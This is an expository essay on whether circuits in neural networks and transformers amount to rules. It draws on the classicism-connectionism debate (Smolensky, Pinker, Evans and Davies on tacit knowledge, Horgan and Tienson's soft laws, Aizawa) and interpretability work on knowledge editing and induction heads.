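He called each update a microdecision. Once a unit stops fluctuating, part of the answer is settled, which he called a macrodecision. The macrodecisions came in essentially the same order as the student's steps: total resistance and current almost together, then the voltage across the first resistor, then the voltage across the second. This order arises because the units that the question fixes never fluctuate, so the quantities most closely tied to them settle first and then help to steady the rest. Someone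 who saw only the macrodecisions would wrongly conclude that the network was applying one law after another.

If a question has exactly one right answer and the network has unlimited time, it is certain to find that answer. In 30 runs with limited time, it was right 28 times. If the information in a question is contradictory, the network still satisfies as many constraints as it can. It can violate Ohm's law if it has to, Smolensky wrote, "but if it needn't violate the law, it won't." If a question gives too little information, the network gives one of the answers that fit.

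Smolensky used the model to reinterpret the distinction in linguistics between competence, the knowledge a person has, and performance, what the person does with it. For this network, the competence theory is the function from questions to correct answers, which the laws of physics state exactly. The performance theory describes how the units change from moment to moment, without using the laws of physics. A classical performance theory would normally include the rules of the competence theory and add memory limits and slips to explain errors, but in this network the same process produces both right and wrong answers. Smolensky considered the competence theory extremely important, but he thought the appearance of hard rules inside the network was an illusion that vanishes when conditions are less than ideal.

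This counts against calling a circuit a rule because its intermediate results appear in the right order. It does not show that trained transformers work this way, since Smolensky and Riley chose the units and atoms from the equations and the network learned nothing. The network's units also stand for concepts that physicists consciously use, such as current, so it illustrates soft constraints better than it illustrates Smolensky's hypothesis about units below the conceptual level.

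### Coffee in a cup and coffee in a can

A rule in Marcus's sense treats every value of a variable alike. Defenders of such rules would also like each value to be the same item wherever it occurs, but Smolensky denied that the contents of a network's states are constant in this way. At a meeting in 1984, Pylyshyn had suggested finding the part of a network's state that represents coffee by taking the pattern of activity for a cup with coffee and subtracting the pattern for a cup without coffee.

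Using an imaginary set of features, Smolensky took the representation of a cup with coffee and subtracted that of a cup without coffee. The remaining features include a burnt odor and hot liquid, but also brown liquid with curved sides and brown liquid touching porcelain, so they represent coffee as it occurs in a cup. Starting with a can of coffee or a man with coffee would leave different features. He concluded that "coffee" corresponds to a family of patterns that resemble each other, and that this resemblance plays almost the same role in a network as exact identity does in a symbolic program. A symbol's context in a symbolic program consists of the other symbols around it, whereas in a network the context changes the symbol's internal structure.

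Fodor and Pylyshyn replied with an example of a valid inference. Turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. The conclusion follows because "slower than" means the same relation in both premises and that relation is transitive, meaning that if it holds between A and B and between B and C, it holds between A and C. If the meaning of "slower than" shifted with the things compared, they argued, it would be hard to see why the conclusion follows. Calling the two relations similar helps only if someone can specify a kind of similarity that guarantees the conclusion. It is not enough that both are transitive. "Furrier than" is transitive too, but if turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are furrier than Ferraris, nothing follows about whether turtles are slower than Ferraris.

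This is a good objection to a vague appeal to resemblance, but it shows only that differences between the patterns must not affect the inference, not that the patterns must be identical. Suppose the pattern for "slower than" is (2, 1) in one sentence and (2, 5) in another. A component that reads only the first number gets 2 both times, so it treats the patterns alike. More generally, a component that multiplies its input by a matrix $W$ gives the same output for any two vectors whose difference $d$ satisfies $Wd = 0$. A constituent can therefore vary with context, as Smolensky said, and still make the same contribution every time. Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves required only that a word make "approximately the same semantic contribution" to each expression it occurs in.

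Researchers can test whether Smolensky's account of context applies to a transformer circuit by patching a word's vector from one sentence into another. If later components respond differently depending on which sentence the vector came from, the account applies. If they respond the same way, the circuit has a constant constituent in the only sense that matters to how it operates.

### Marks that a rule should have

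The past-tense dispute also produced a more concrete checklist. McClelland and Patterson, in *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*, attacked a specific theory that Pinker and his collaborators had developed by then. According to it, speakers form regular past tenses with a symbolic rule and retrieve exceptions such as "went" from a separate memory. Such a rule should have four marks:

- It is discrete, so it either applies or doesn't.
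- It is uniform in application. It takes any verb stem, regardless of the verb's sound, meaning or frequency.
- A child acquires it suddenly. Pinker had described the moment as an epiphany.
- It is separable from the mechanism for exceptions, so that brain damage, for instance, could impair one and spare the other.

McClelland and Patterson argued that the evidence from people contradicts this theory. Against its claim of uniformity, they cited an experiment by Michael Ramscar with the invented verb "frink". People tended to say "frank" when the context suggested a meaning like "drink", but were more likely to say "frinked" when it suggested "blink". This should not happen if the regular ending applies regardless of meaning.

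The evidence for sudden acquisition depended on the period chosen. Pinker's side had reported that a child called Adam first made an error like "goed" during three months in which his marking of regular verbs rose from 0 to 100 percent. James Hoeffner pointed out that the same error also fell within a six-month period in which the rate rose from 24 to 44 percent. The 100 percent figure was based on eight observations.

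Ten patients with brain damage produced 37 percent of irregular past tenses correctly but only 20 percent of regular ones, which seemed to show that the rule could be damaged separately. But regular past tenses tend to end in longer clusters of consonants. When researchers matched the verbs for this kind of complexity, the advantage disappeared, with scores of 26 percent for irregular verbs and 29 percent for regular ones.

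McClelland and Patterson were writing about people, but three of their marks of a rule also apply well to circuits. Researchers can test whether a component's effect changes abruptly or smoothly as its input changes gradually, whether the component does the same thing for every word, and whether ablating it impairs one behavior and spares others. Some circuits do form suddenly during training, but this is weaker evidence of a rule because a network could also memorize a list suddenly.

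McClelland and Patterson thought that a single network had an advantage because most exceptions are partly regular. "Kept" changes the vowel of "keep" but also adds the regular "t", and 59 percent of the 181 irregular verbs they counted have past tenses ending in "d" or "t". A network can reuse the connections that handle regular verbs for these verbs too. But finding that two circuits in a transformer share components, and so are not fully separable, would hardly prove that neither is a rule, since procedures in an ordinary program often share subroutines.

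McClelland and Patterson also conceded that a network can closely approximate a categorical rule when the relation between input and output is completely regular, as with the English "-ing" form. This limits what the checklist can do for modular addition and copying, which are also completely regular. Both sides expect nearly uniform outputs on such tasks, so only the way the network arrives at them can distinguish the two accounts. McClelland and Patterson also allowed that experiments might not be able to distinguish their theory from one with graded, probabilistic rules. A circuit that lacks the four marks is therefore not the kind of rule that Pinker defended, but it could still be a rule of another kind.

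### Rules that belong to the problem

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, explain why rules describe a network so well if it contains none, using three levels of analysis that the vision scientist David Marr distinguished. The computational level concerns the problem a system solves and the ideal solution to it. The algorithmic level concerns the processes and representations by which the system approximates that solution, and the implementation level concerns their physical form. For example, aerodynamics explains why birds can fly, while feathers and muscles explain how they do it.

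Griffiths and colleagues place symbolic systems such as grammar and logic at the computational level. They regard the text, computer code and mathematics that language models learn from as products of such systems. A network that comes close to reproducing this material will behave lawfully, and the grammar of English partly explains why, even if the network does nothing like applying grammatical rules. This makes the connectionist reading considerably stronger, because the rules fit the behavior well as a result of training rather than by coincidence.

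Griffiths and colleagues mainly challenged an inference about people. Psychologists had inferred from people's ability to combine ideas and produce new sentences that the mind runs on symbols. Griffiths and colleagues replied that neural networks now do much the same, so the behavior alone is no longer evidence for symbols at the algorithmic level. They left open whether networks implement symbolic systems or eliminate them, in Pinker and Prince's terms, and thought the truth probably lies in between. They said that finding out will take both interpretability research and philosophical work on when one system counts as implementing another. They cited mixed evidence from circuits, describing induction heads' copying as largely independent of content but noting that circuits often break when the input changes slightly.

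Part of their case for rule-like behavior in networks came from a small transformer that the cognitive scientists Brenden Lake (one of the five coauthors) and Marco Baroni had trained on many miniature languages. In these languages, some invented words stand for colored discs and others for operations, such as repeating the preceding color three times. The network sees a few examples and has to interpret a new string. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) tested the best-performing version on 100 new strings, trying each with every assignment of words to colors. It got 51 strings right under all assignments and 25 wrong under all assignments. On one string, its accuracy was 62 percent when the color it had to generalize to was green and 16 percent when it was yellow. Its training had included operations that repeat a color two to eight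 times, but it could not learn to repeat one nine times or just once.

A symbolic rule for repetition would treat yellow like any other color, so these results fit the connectionist reading, at least for this one small network. They fit Smolensky's version less well, because he expected networks to depart from rules in sensible ways, and failing to repeat a color once after managing eight repetitions is not very sensible.

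Goodale and Mascarenhas drew a different conclusion because they were defending Fodor and Pylyshyn. They considered minds whose language has only four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. They granted that a list might be the most efficient way to store this language. But a list doesn't explain why every such mind has all four sentences, whereas an analysis into a relation and two terms does. On their account, a symbolic description can be necessary to explain a pattern even when the underlying mechanism is a list. This is close to what Griffiths and colleagues say about the computational level, although the two groups disagree about how much networks have achieved.

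### What success on a task can prove

Researchers often say that a transformer has learned a rule because it does well on a task that calls for one. Buder-Gröndahl, Guo and Asokan (2022), in *Do Transformers know symbolic rules, and would we know if they did?*, spelled out the reasoning:

1. A rule describes the task.
2. The model succeeds at the task.
3. The model would fail at the task if it had not internalized the rule.
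4. Therefore, the model has internalized the rule.

Researchers usually give experimental evidence for the first two premises and assume the third. To support it, they would need a baseline showing how well a system without the rule can do, but Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues found that such baselines were missing. This gap is serious because a system without the rule could pass the same test, as Aizawa's list of sums does.

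They used "rule" to mean something abstract, like Marcus's operations over variables, so "map *a* to *a* and *b* to *b*" doesn't count, even for a system that handles only those two letters. The rival explanation they took most seriously is similarity between embeddings, the vectors a model first assigns to tokens. If two words have similar embeddings, a model that has learned how to respond to one will respond in much the same way to the other, and so will seem to have abstracted away from the particular word.

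An experiment with T5, a transformer that reads a text and writes another, illustrates the difficulty. The researchers split 20 letters into two sets of ten and gave the model four tasks. It had to copy or reverse a string, judge whether one string was a copy or a reversal of another, recognize palindromes, and detect repeated letters. When trained on one set of letters and tested on the other, the model was between 88 and 100 percent accurate, which makes it look very much as if it were following an abstract rule.

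Then they made the letters predict the answers in training. For example, all the palindromes might use the first set and all the other strings the second. In testing, they swapped the sets, so a model that had learned to look only at which letters occurred, and not at their order, would get nearly everything wrong. T5 scored 10 percent or less on all three judging tasks, but 72 to 75 percent on copying and reversing. When they removed the link between letters and answers from about a tenth of the training examples, T5 reached roughly 90 percent on palindromes but still no more than 30 percent on repeated letters.

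Neither result is conclusive. The first does not rule out some trick with embeddings. The second shows that T5 takes a shortcut when the training data allow one, but such a model might still use an abstract rule when no shortcut is available. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues concluded that the question was open and that answering it would probably require analyzing the algorithm inside the model.

They also suggested that the symbolic system might be the model together with its input and output text. No circuit inside the model would then contain the whole rule. T5 copies a string one token at a time and can return to the input at each step, much as a processor reads from and writes to memory, but it has to judge a string in a single step. If the text is part of the system, this difference would explain why copying generalized better.

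### How far looking inside helps

Circuit analysis makes the third premise unnecessary, because a researcher who can show how a model does a task doesn't need to argue that it could not have done it any other way. According to Barez and colleagues, the circuit framework adds this to the study of isolated representations by making explicit how components causally interact. It also lets researchers test particular alternatives to a rule. If similar embeddings explain the behavior, overwriting a token's vector with a very dissimilar one should disrupt the behavior. If the network uses something like a list, damaging the network should remove entries one at a time.

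Smolensky's network would probably fail a test of the second kind, although it passes on its outputs and on the order of its macrodecisions. Deleting the atom for "current down, resistance same, voltage down" should make the network worse at that combination and leave the rest of Ohm's law more or less intact. A single mechanism for Ohm's law would not lose one combination while keeping the others. The model therefore shows that the sequence of intermediate results is not reliable evidence of a rule, but it doesn't show that we couldn't distinguish a rule from an imitation by intervening.

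Before trusting a method that finds rules in circuits, one would also want a baseline for how often it finds them in networks that have none. Comparing a circuit with random components of the same size doesn't provide that baseline. A better control would be to apply the whole method to a network that has memorized a table, or to one built so that Smolensky's soft constraints describe it, and see whether the method finds a rule there too.

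Researchers' findings also depend on the form of description they start with. Barez and colleagues mention work from the 1990s on recurrent networks, which read a sentence one piece at a time. Researchers sorted the networks' internal states into a limited number of categories, then described each network as a finite-state automaton, a machine that steps between a fixed set of states. A good fit would show that the automaton describes the network well, but the researchers had already chosen to look for an automaton.

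Even when a circuit matches a rule very well, a connectionist can say that it only approximates the rule. This defense becomes implausible if the approximation is close enough. The voltages in a computer chip also vary continuously, but nobody denies that the chip carries out its program, because the variations are too small to change what the next part of the chip does. To resist the same conclusion about a transformer circuit, the connectionist has to find cases where the circuit departs from the rule and this changes the model's answers on inputs the rule is supposed to cover.

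## The view that the circuits are soft or tacit rules

Someone who finds the honeycomb too weak a comparison for a circuit, and the adding machine too strong, can call the circuit's rule tacit or soft. A rule is tacit if the system holds it as one mechanism instead of a stored statement, and soft if it has exceptions even when nothing has broken. A rule can be one without the other, though the two are easy to confuse because both sound like weaker versions of a proper rule. The adder wired into a pocket calculator has a tacit rule with no exceptions unless it breaks, while a doctor who follows printed guidelines but sets them aside for an unusual patient has a soft rule that is written down.

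### A hundred dispositions or twenty

The philosopher Gareth Evans explained tacit knowledge with a toy language in 1981, and *Interpreting Images*, a chapter on how people understand pictures, goes through his reasoning in detail. The language has ten names and ten predicates, which make 100 sentences, such as "John is happy" and "Harry is sad". A theory of what they mean could consist of 100 statements, one for each sentence. It could also consist of 20, one for each name and one for each predicate, which combine to give the meaning of every sentence. Both theories give each sentence the same meaning, so we can't tell which one a speaker knows from her answers about what the sentences mean.

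Evans looked for the difference in what causes the speaker's answers. A speaker who tacitly knows the long theory has 100 separate dispositions. A speaker who tacitly knows the short one has 20, and the disposition for "John" produces a judgment only in combination with the disposition for a predicate. Evans had to exclude a weak sense of "disposition", in which the speaker with 100 dispositions also has a disposition to take any sentence beginning with "John" to be about John, simply because she has memorized ten such sentences. He therefore required "full-blooded" dispositions, in which a single state helps to cause all ten judgments.

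This may be circular, because it explains the disposition for "John" partly by the dispositions for predicates, and vice versa. In 1987 the philosopher Martin Davies avoided the problem by comparing whole sentences. The short theory's statements about the words in "Harry is sad" and "John is happy" determine what "Harry is happy" means. If a speaker tacitly knows the short theory, the states that cause her to understand those two sentences must be enough to make her understand "Harry is happy", even if she has never heard it. Ten sentences that use each name and each predicate once would therefore involve all 20 states, which would be enough for the other 90 sentences. If a speaker instead has 100 separate dispositions, the states that cause her to understand one sentence are never enough for another.

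Davies then described a case that meets this criterion but shouldn't. Someone's brain stores the 100 meanings in 100 compartments, which happen to lie in ten rows and ten columns. Each row holds the sentences with one name, each column holds the sentences with one predicate, and nutrients reach the compartments along the rows and columns. Blocking the row for "John" destroys the ability to understand all ten sentences about John, just as losing a single state for "John" would. But this person has only memorized 100 sentences. Davies therefore added a requirement about revision. If a speaker changes her mind about what one sentence means, the change should carry over to the other sentences that depend on the same part, which doesn't happen with the compartments.

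### Telling a copying mechanism from a table

Neither Evans nor Davies was writing about transformers, but their criterion extends naturally to circuits. Suppose a device receives one of four tokens, whose vectors are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and should output the same vector. A copying mechanism can do this with two channels, each of which passes on one of the two numbers. A table can do it with four units, one for each token $t$. If the input is $x$, the table's output is

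$$y = \sum_t \max(0,\; t \cdot x - 1)\, t,$$

where $t \cdot x$ is what one gets by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. For each of the four tokens, the matching unit gets 1 and the others get 0, so the table's answers are exactly the same as the copying mechanism's.

Ablation affects the copying mechanism and the table differently. Setting the second channel of the copying mechanism to zero harms all four tokens in the same way, so that (1, 1) and (1, −1) both come out as (1, 0), and the other two both come out as (−1, 0). Removing the table's unit for (1, 1) changes only that token, which comes out as (0, 0). The two devices also treat a new token differently. The copying mechanism passes on (0, 1) unchanged, but none of the table's units responds to it.

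Davies's compartments show how such a test could mislead. In a transformer, an attention head might deliver each token's vector to a table in a later layer. Ablating the head would stop every token from getting through, even though the table produces the answers from a separate entry for each token. A component that matters for every token could therefore just be delivering input. To rule this out, researchers have to ablate parts of the component that transforms the content, and they should also try the revision test. In the copying mechanism, reversing the sign of the second channel swaps the answers for (1, 1) and (1, −1), and also swaps those for the other two tokens. In the table, rewriting a single unit's output can give (1, 1) its new answer without changing the other three.

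Real models complicate this because they can use several mechanisms for one behavior. The indirect-object circuit, for example, has backup heads that compensate when researchers ablate others. A model might also copy names with one mechanism and numbers with another, and use a lookup table for a few odd tokens. It would then have a tacit rule for copying names, but not for copying tokens in general. Whether a model has a tacit rule therefore depends on exactly how the rule is stated, and "the model has a tacit rule for copying" is too vague to test.

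### Tacit knowledge in language models

In 1990 Davies applied his account to connectionist networks and concluded that those with distributed representations, in which a concept is a pattern over many units, would not meet its conditions. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding 2025) lists three. The inputs and outputs must mean something. The processing must be causally systematic, so that when several steps from input to output share a pattern, one component acts as "a causal common factor" behind all of them. And inputs of the same type must share some property that makes the system treat them alike. Davies thought these networks failed the last condition because, as Smolensky had described, the pattern for coffee changes with its context. If the inputs about coffee have no pattern in common, nothing ensures that they engage the same mechanism.

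Budding replied that this condition is too strict for language models. Inputs with similar meanings don't need an identical part if the model represents them with nearby vectors, because nearby vectors tend to be processed similarly. The main evidence comes from a 2022 experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues. Using a form of activation patching, they found that MLPs in the middle layers mattered most to completing a sentence like "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They then edited the weights of one such MLP so that the model put the tower in another city. The change carried over to most paraphrases and didn't affect most unrelated facts. After an edit that placed the tower in Berlin, the model mentioned passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. If the model had memorized each phrasing separately, the edit should have changed only one. Budding considered this compelling but preliminary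 evidence that some language models have tacit knowledge in Davies's sense.

The edits support this conclusion better than the point about closeness does. Two vectors that lie close together can fall on opposite sides of a unit's threshold and set off different processing, and two distant vectors can be processed the same way, as the patterns for "slower than" were. The conclusion depends on whether the same mechanism handles both vectors, which only interventions show.

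The rule in this experiment is also very narrow. The edit suggests that the model has one entry for the Eiffel Tower's location that serves many phrasings, but a table with one row per landmark would behave the same way. The corresponding speaker of Evans's toy language would have a separate disposition for each of the 100 sentences and understand each one in several accents. The experiment therefore supports tacit knowledge of particular facts, but it is not evidence that one mechanism handles all landmarks, which is the sort of generality that a rule for copying or adding would need.

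Budding mentioned two reasons for caution. Some edits failed to carry over to paraphrases or affected unrelated facts, and in 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well as edits at the location Meng's method had identified. This is a serious problem for the argument, because if an edit works almost anywhere, its success may only show that researchers can insert a common factor, not that the model was already using one there. In an interview for Cursor's *ChatGPT knows a lot, but does it have real knowledge?*, Budding accepted that tacit knowledge is a limited form of knowledge.

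Budding's paper does not seem to have received a published reply yet. Its conclusion appears to conflict with Guarini's verdict on tacit rules in *Rules and Representations in the Classicism-Connectionism Debate*, but Guarini used his own definition of "tacit rule", so the two may not actually disagree.

### Exceptions that nobody can list

The idea of soft rules comes from Horgan and Tienson, who called their position "representations without rules". The name is slightly misleading because, as Aizawa pointed out, they still held that soft laws govern thought.

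They distinguished three kinds of law:

- An exceptionless law holds whenever its conditions do. If Newton's law of gravitation is true, any two masses attract each other with exactly the force it gives. Such a law can also be about probabilities, like the laws of radioactive decay.
- A quasi-exceptionless law can fail, but only because of something at a lower level of description, such as damage to the hardware.
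- A soft law can fail even when everything at the lower levels is in order.

One psychological generalization is that if someone wants a beer and believes she can get one by going to the refrigerator, she will go to the refrigerator. Some exceptions to it are not psychological, such as when she has a stroke or a falling jumbo jet hits her. Others are psychological, such as when she would rather not miss the conversation, is on a diet, or believes there is a bomb wired to the refrigerator. Cognitive scientists traditionally expected research to eventually build all the psychological exceptions into the law, making it quasi-exceptionless.

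Horgan and Tienson thought that nobody could ever complete this work. They gave the example of a professional basketball player deciding whether to pass or shoot. The decision can depend on factors such as the player's speed, how well the player is shooting and passing that night, the positions, speeds and skills of four teammates and five opponents, where the referees are standing, the time remaining, and the tempo of the game. They took this to be typical of human decisions and concluded that nobody could list all the relevant factors, even in principle. However, a long list of factors can still be finite. Aizawa remarked that they were merely extrapolating from such examples in a different direction from everyone else.

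They had no transformers in mind, but their idea of a soft rule is easy to apply to one. One example is the rule that the model continues a repeated sequence the way it went before. After "Mr D", suppose the heads that continue repetitions add 3 to the logit of "urs", while other components, responding to something else in the text, add 4 to the logit of "rake". If no other tokens are in contention, the probability of "urs" is $e^3/(e^3+e^4)$, or about 27 percent, and the top prediction is "rake". The rule has failed even though nothing in the model has malfunctioned. A faulty memory chip that garbled the weights would cause the other kind of exception, which is due to malfunction. Choosing the next token at random doesn't make a rule soft either, because a rule that gives "urs" a probability of 27 percent could hold without exception.

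For a transformer, though, the exceptions can't be endless in principle. With 50,000 possible tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ texts of 20 tokens, which is too many to check but still finite. The more realistic version of the soft view is that no description short enough to be useful would cover all the exceptions.

Horgan and Tienson also claimed that everyday psychological laws differ in kind from the basic laws of physics, which they thought need no such "other things being equal" clause. *Horgan and Tienson on Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2000) disputed this, arguing that their case was unpersuasive. If that criticism is right, a circuit's rule could have exceptions and still be a rule in much the same sense that the laws of physics are laws.

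Horgan and Tienson (1994), in *A nonclassical framework for cognitive science*, offered an alternative to the classical picture by revising Marr's three levels. They replaced the algorithm in the middle with a broader level of mathematical design, and proposed to describe that level with dynamical systems theory, which studies how a system's state changes over time. They thought this approach suited connectionism but did not depend on it. If circuit research finds an algorithm that accurately describes the middle level, there is less need for a nonclassical replacement there.

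### Whether exact units leave room for soft rules

Horgan and Tienson anticipated the objection that Aizawa developed into his Syntactic Argument. The objection is that if exact rules for the units, together with the meanings of the patterns, determine exact rules for the representations, then it seems the representations cannot follow soft rules.

Aizawa's simplest example is a network with two input units and two output units, each on (1) or off (0). The input 00 means that no dog is present, 01 means a dog on the right, 10 a dog on the left, and 11 dogs on both sides. The output 00 means "do not start fleeing", and any other output means "start fleeing". Suppose the network turns 00 into 00 and every other input into 11. Replacing the patterns with their meanings gives four rules, such as "if a dog is present on the left, start fleeing", and these rules can fail only if something in the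 hardware fails.

He extended this to larger networks by adding rules of the same kind. If units between the input and the output also have meanings, the rules lead from each representation to the next. Without these added rules, the argument would imply that a chess player's mind is one enormous table that maps positions to moves, which Aizawa agreed is wrong.

Horgan and Tienson replied that different patterns can realize the same representation. They imagined two networks that differ only in the weights they had before training. After training, both go into state C when given A alone and into state D when given B alone, but C and D are incompatible. Given A and B together, one network settles into C and the other into D. They concluded that what the input represents does not determine what happens next.

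Aizawa answered that there is still a fact about what any particular network will do. When patterns with the same meaning lead to different outputs, he joined the outputs with "or". Suppose, in the dog network, 01 also means that no dog is present. The rule then becomes "if no dog is present, start fleeing or do not start fleeing". He counted this rule as quasi-exceptionless because one or the other always happens.

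This is the weakest part of Aizawa's argument. He uses an "or" to keep his rules free of exceptions, but a rule that allows every outcome predicts nothing. The informative generalization would be that the network doesn't flee when no dog is present, and that has exceptions even though nothing is broken. People who call a circuit a rule mean something informative like this, so Aizawa's rules don't help them much.

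Horgan and Tienson had also required laws to be tractable. They meant, roughly, that the laws must be general and systematic enough to form a program, and that a bare list of inputs and outputs is not. Aizawa objected that such a list can be a program. In the programming language Pascal, for instance, a single "case" statement can give a separate output for each input. The standard theory of computation requires only that a program be finite. The theory of computational complexity does treat some tasks as intractable, typically because the computation they require grows exponentially with the size of the input, but a network with a fixed number of input units has only one input size. Aizawa added that even if the lists were intractable, the network would have intractable laws without exceptions, which is not what Horgan and Tienson wanted.

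The point about input size is less convincing for transformers, which accept texts of any length up to some maximum. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a list of responses to every text of $n$ tokens needs $50{,}000^n$ entries, while the number of weights stays the same. Such a list is intractable in a fairly ordinary sense. Aizawa could avoid the list by stating rules that lead from one layer's representations to the next layer's. These would have to be equations rather than entries in a table, because the activations vary continuously. He had already suggested that a unit's activity might stand for something like a degree of confidence, and that an equation could relate the degrees in the input to those in the output.

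Equations of this kind suit attention heads, which match by degree. They also suggest how both sides could be right about the same circuit, since a rule about what the circuit contributes may be exact even if a rule about what the whole model does is soft. For example, it might be an exact law that certain heads add 3 to the logit of the repeated token, but only a soft law that the model outputs that token.

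*Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990) distinguished two accounts of how a network relates to the classical theory of its behavior. On the standard connectionist account, Smolensky's, the network lacks even tacit knowledge of the theory. On what the paper called a "rogue" account, one of two systems, or one of two aspects of a single system, embodies the theory. A circuit would fit the rogue account if it always made the same contribution but the model's other components could outweigh it. The circuit would then be a tacit rule, and the model's behavior would follow a soft one. Researchers could check this by ablating the competing components. If the exceptions to the rule disappear, they came from outside the circuit, and if they remain, the circuit itself only approximates the rule.

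### Whether explicitness comes in degrees

Calling a circuit a tacit rule suggests a clear contrast with explicit rules, but Kirsh argued in 1990 that people's intuitions about "explicit" and "implicit" are confused and even inconsistent. He proposed a new criterion based on constant-time processing, which in computer science means processing that takes no longer when the input is larger. Hadley (1995), in *The "explicit-implicit" distinction*, objected that this is much too strict, because it implies that virtually no sentence of a natural language represents anything explicitly. Presumably this is because longer sentences take longer to understand. Hadley thought the ordinary distinction was sound, proposed definitions that preserve most of the clear intuitions about it, and argued that the debate between classicists and connectionists was therefore meaningful.

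A constant-time criterion for explicitness could be too broad for transformers. A transformer passes every text through the same number of layers, so if layers count as steps, anything it computes in a single pass takes constant time. Everything the weights contribute to the next token, including what circuits do, might then count as explicit. In that case, the criterion would not distinguish between a machine that reads its instructions from a tape and one that has them built in.

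Kirsh's approach suggests that explicitness can come in degrees, depending on how much work it takes to get at the information. Budding used a similar idea but considered the observer's work, so that a rule is explicit if a programmer can simply read it off and tacit if finding it takes a lot of interpretation. On that definition, a rule in a network becomes less tacit as interpretability tools improve, even if the network stays the same. Budding also described a different sense, in which a rule is explicit if anyone could describe it in principle, however hard it is to find. A circuit that researchers fully understood only after a lot of interpretation would be tacit in Budding's first sense but explicit in the second.

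Asking whether some process in the system reads the rule is a more useful way to decide what kind of rule a circuit is, and the answer is much less a matter of degree. If a user prompts a language model to answer every question with the second name mentioned, the model has an explicit rule, because changing "second" to "first" in the prompt changes its behavior while the weights stay the same. If training has produced a circuit that picks the second name, there is no such instruction to change, so changing the behavior requires altering the circuit itself.

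The facts in Meng's experiment are a harder case. On the interpretation Budding reports, an MLP works somewhat like a store of keys and values. The vector for "Space Needle" acts as a key and retrieves a value that carries properties such as the building's location, which later layers use. This is quite close to reading a stored item, so explicitness may well come in degrees for facts. But the MLP retrieves information about a building, not an instruction for processing that information. No component retrieves the supposed rule of an induction head, which lies in how the head and its partner in an earlier layer act on a text.

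## Whether induction heads apply one operation to any content

An induction head and the earlier-layer head it relies on meet Marcus's criterion for a rule if they continue a repeated sequence in the same way whatever tokens it contains. If they work only for some tokens, or work differently for different tokens, they are closer to a list of separate responses.

### How two heads continue a sequence

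*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a mechanism that the same group had previously traced in two-layer transformers without MLPs. In the earlier example, "Mr Dursley was thin and bold. Mr D", the tokens of "Dursley" are "D", "urs" and "ley".

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "urs" then holds the vector for "urs" plus a mark showing that "D" came before it.
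2. In a later layer, the induction head operates at the final "D". Its query comes from that token and its keys come from the marks, so the best match is the position marked with "D", which is that of "urs".
3. The induction head copies the token at that position, which raises the logit of "urs".

If the model outputs "urs", the same steps lead to "ley". A one-layer transformer can't do this because, without the marks, the position of "urs" holds no information about the token before it.

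Written as a rule over variables, the mechanism of induction heads is [A][B] … [A] → [B], where A and B are tokens. Olsson and colleagues write that the rule applies "regardless of what A and B are". They add that the heads don't store a fixed table of which token follows which, although some heads may specialize in certain kinds of tokens.

The arithmetic shows where such specialization could come in. Let $x_t$ be the vector of the current token and $x_j$ the vector of the token at an earlier position $j$. In simplified form, the induction head gives each position a score, turns the scores into shares of attention with the softmax function, and adds up what it copies:

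$$s_j = x_t^\top M x_{j-1}, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j a_j\, C x_j.$$

The matrix $M$ does the matching and the matrix $C$ does the copying. Both are the same for every token, but the rule also requires $M$ to produce a high score whenever the two tokens are identical, and $C$ to raise the logit of whichever token it receives.

Even a head that met both conditions perfectly would apply the rule only partially. Suppose the matching position scores 6 and every other position scores 0. Since $e^6$ is about 403, the matching position gets 403/(403 + 49), or 0.89, of the attention in a text of 50 positions, but only 403/(403 + 499), or 0.45, in a text of 500. The rule still holds fairly well in the longer text, because each of the other 499 positions gets only about 0.001. This spread of attention depends on the length of the text and is the same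 for every A and B, so it doesn't count against the rule's generality over content.

If induction heads matched some tokens more strongly than others, that would be an objection to the claim that they apply one operation to any content. Suppose a match on "urs" scored 9, a match on "the" scored 4, and every other position scored 0. In a text of 50 tokens, the matching position would get 0.99 of the attention for "urs" and 0.53 for "the". A single mechanism would still produce both results, as Davies's criterion requires, but it would not treat every token alike.

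The copying matrix could have the same problem. The group's earlier work tested for copying with eigenvalues, numbers that summarize how a matrix stretches vectors. Imagine a table with a column for each token the head might receive and a row for each token whose logit it might change. The numbers on the diagonal show how much each token raises its own logit, and the eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal. If they are all positive, tokens raise their own logits on average, but there can be exceptions. The table

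$$\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 2 \\ -3 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

has eigenvalues of about 3.7 and 0.3, both positive, yet its second token lowers its own logit by 1. Passing the test is therefore good evidence that a head mostly copies, but it doesn't show that the head copies every token.

### How induction heads form and what depends on them

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In models with at least two layers, induction heads formed abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Over the same period, these models became much better at in-context learning, which means using earlier text to predict later text. Olsson and colleagues measured this by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. The difference rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and then stayed there, whatever the size of the model. (A nat is a unit of log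 probability, so an advantage of 0.4 nats means giving the right token about 1.5 times as much probability.) One-layer models never formed induction heads, and their in-context learning never improved much.

The changes in individual predictions look like a rule taking effect. On the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, the models became much better at completing "The Dursleys", which appears several times. But they became worse at predicting "Mrs Potter" the first time it appears, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. The mistake resembles that of a child who has learned to add "-ed" and says "comed".

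The suddenness is weak evidence of a rule. A previous-token head and an induction head are probably not much use for this purpose until both exist, so their benefit should appear suddenly even if the pair works for only half the vocabulary.

Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture of some models so that each key could include part of the key from the position before it, which lets a head match on the preceding token without relying on a head in an earlier layer. One-layer models with this change did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual. This makes it much more likely that induction heads cause the improvement and don't merely appear at the same time.

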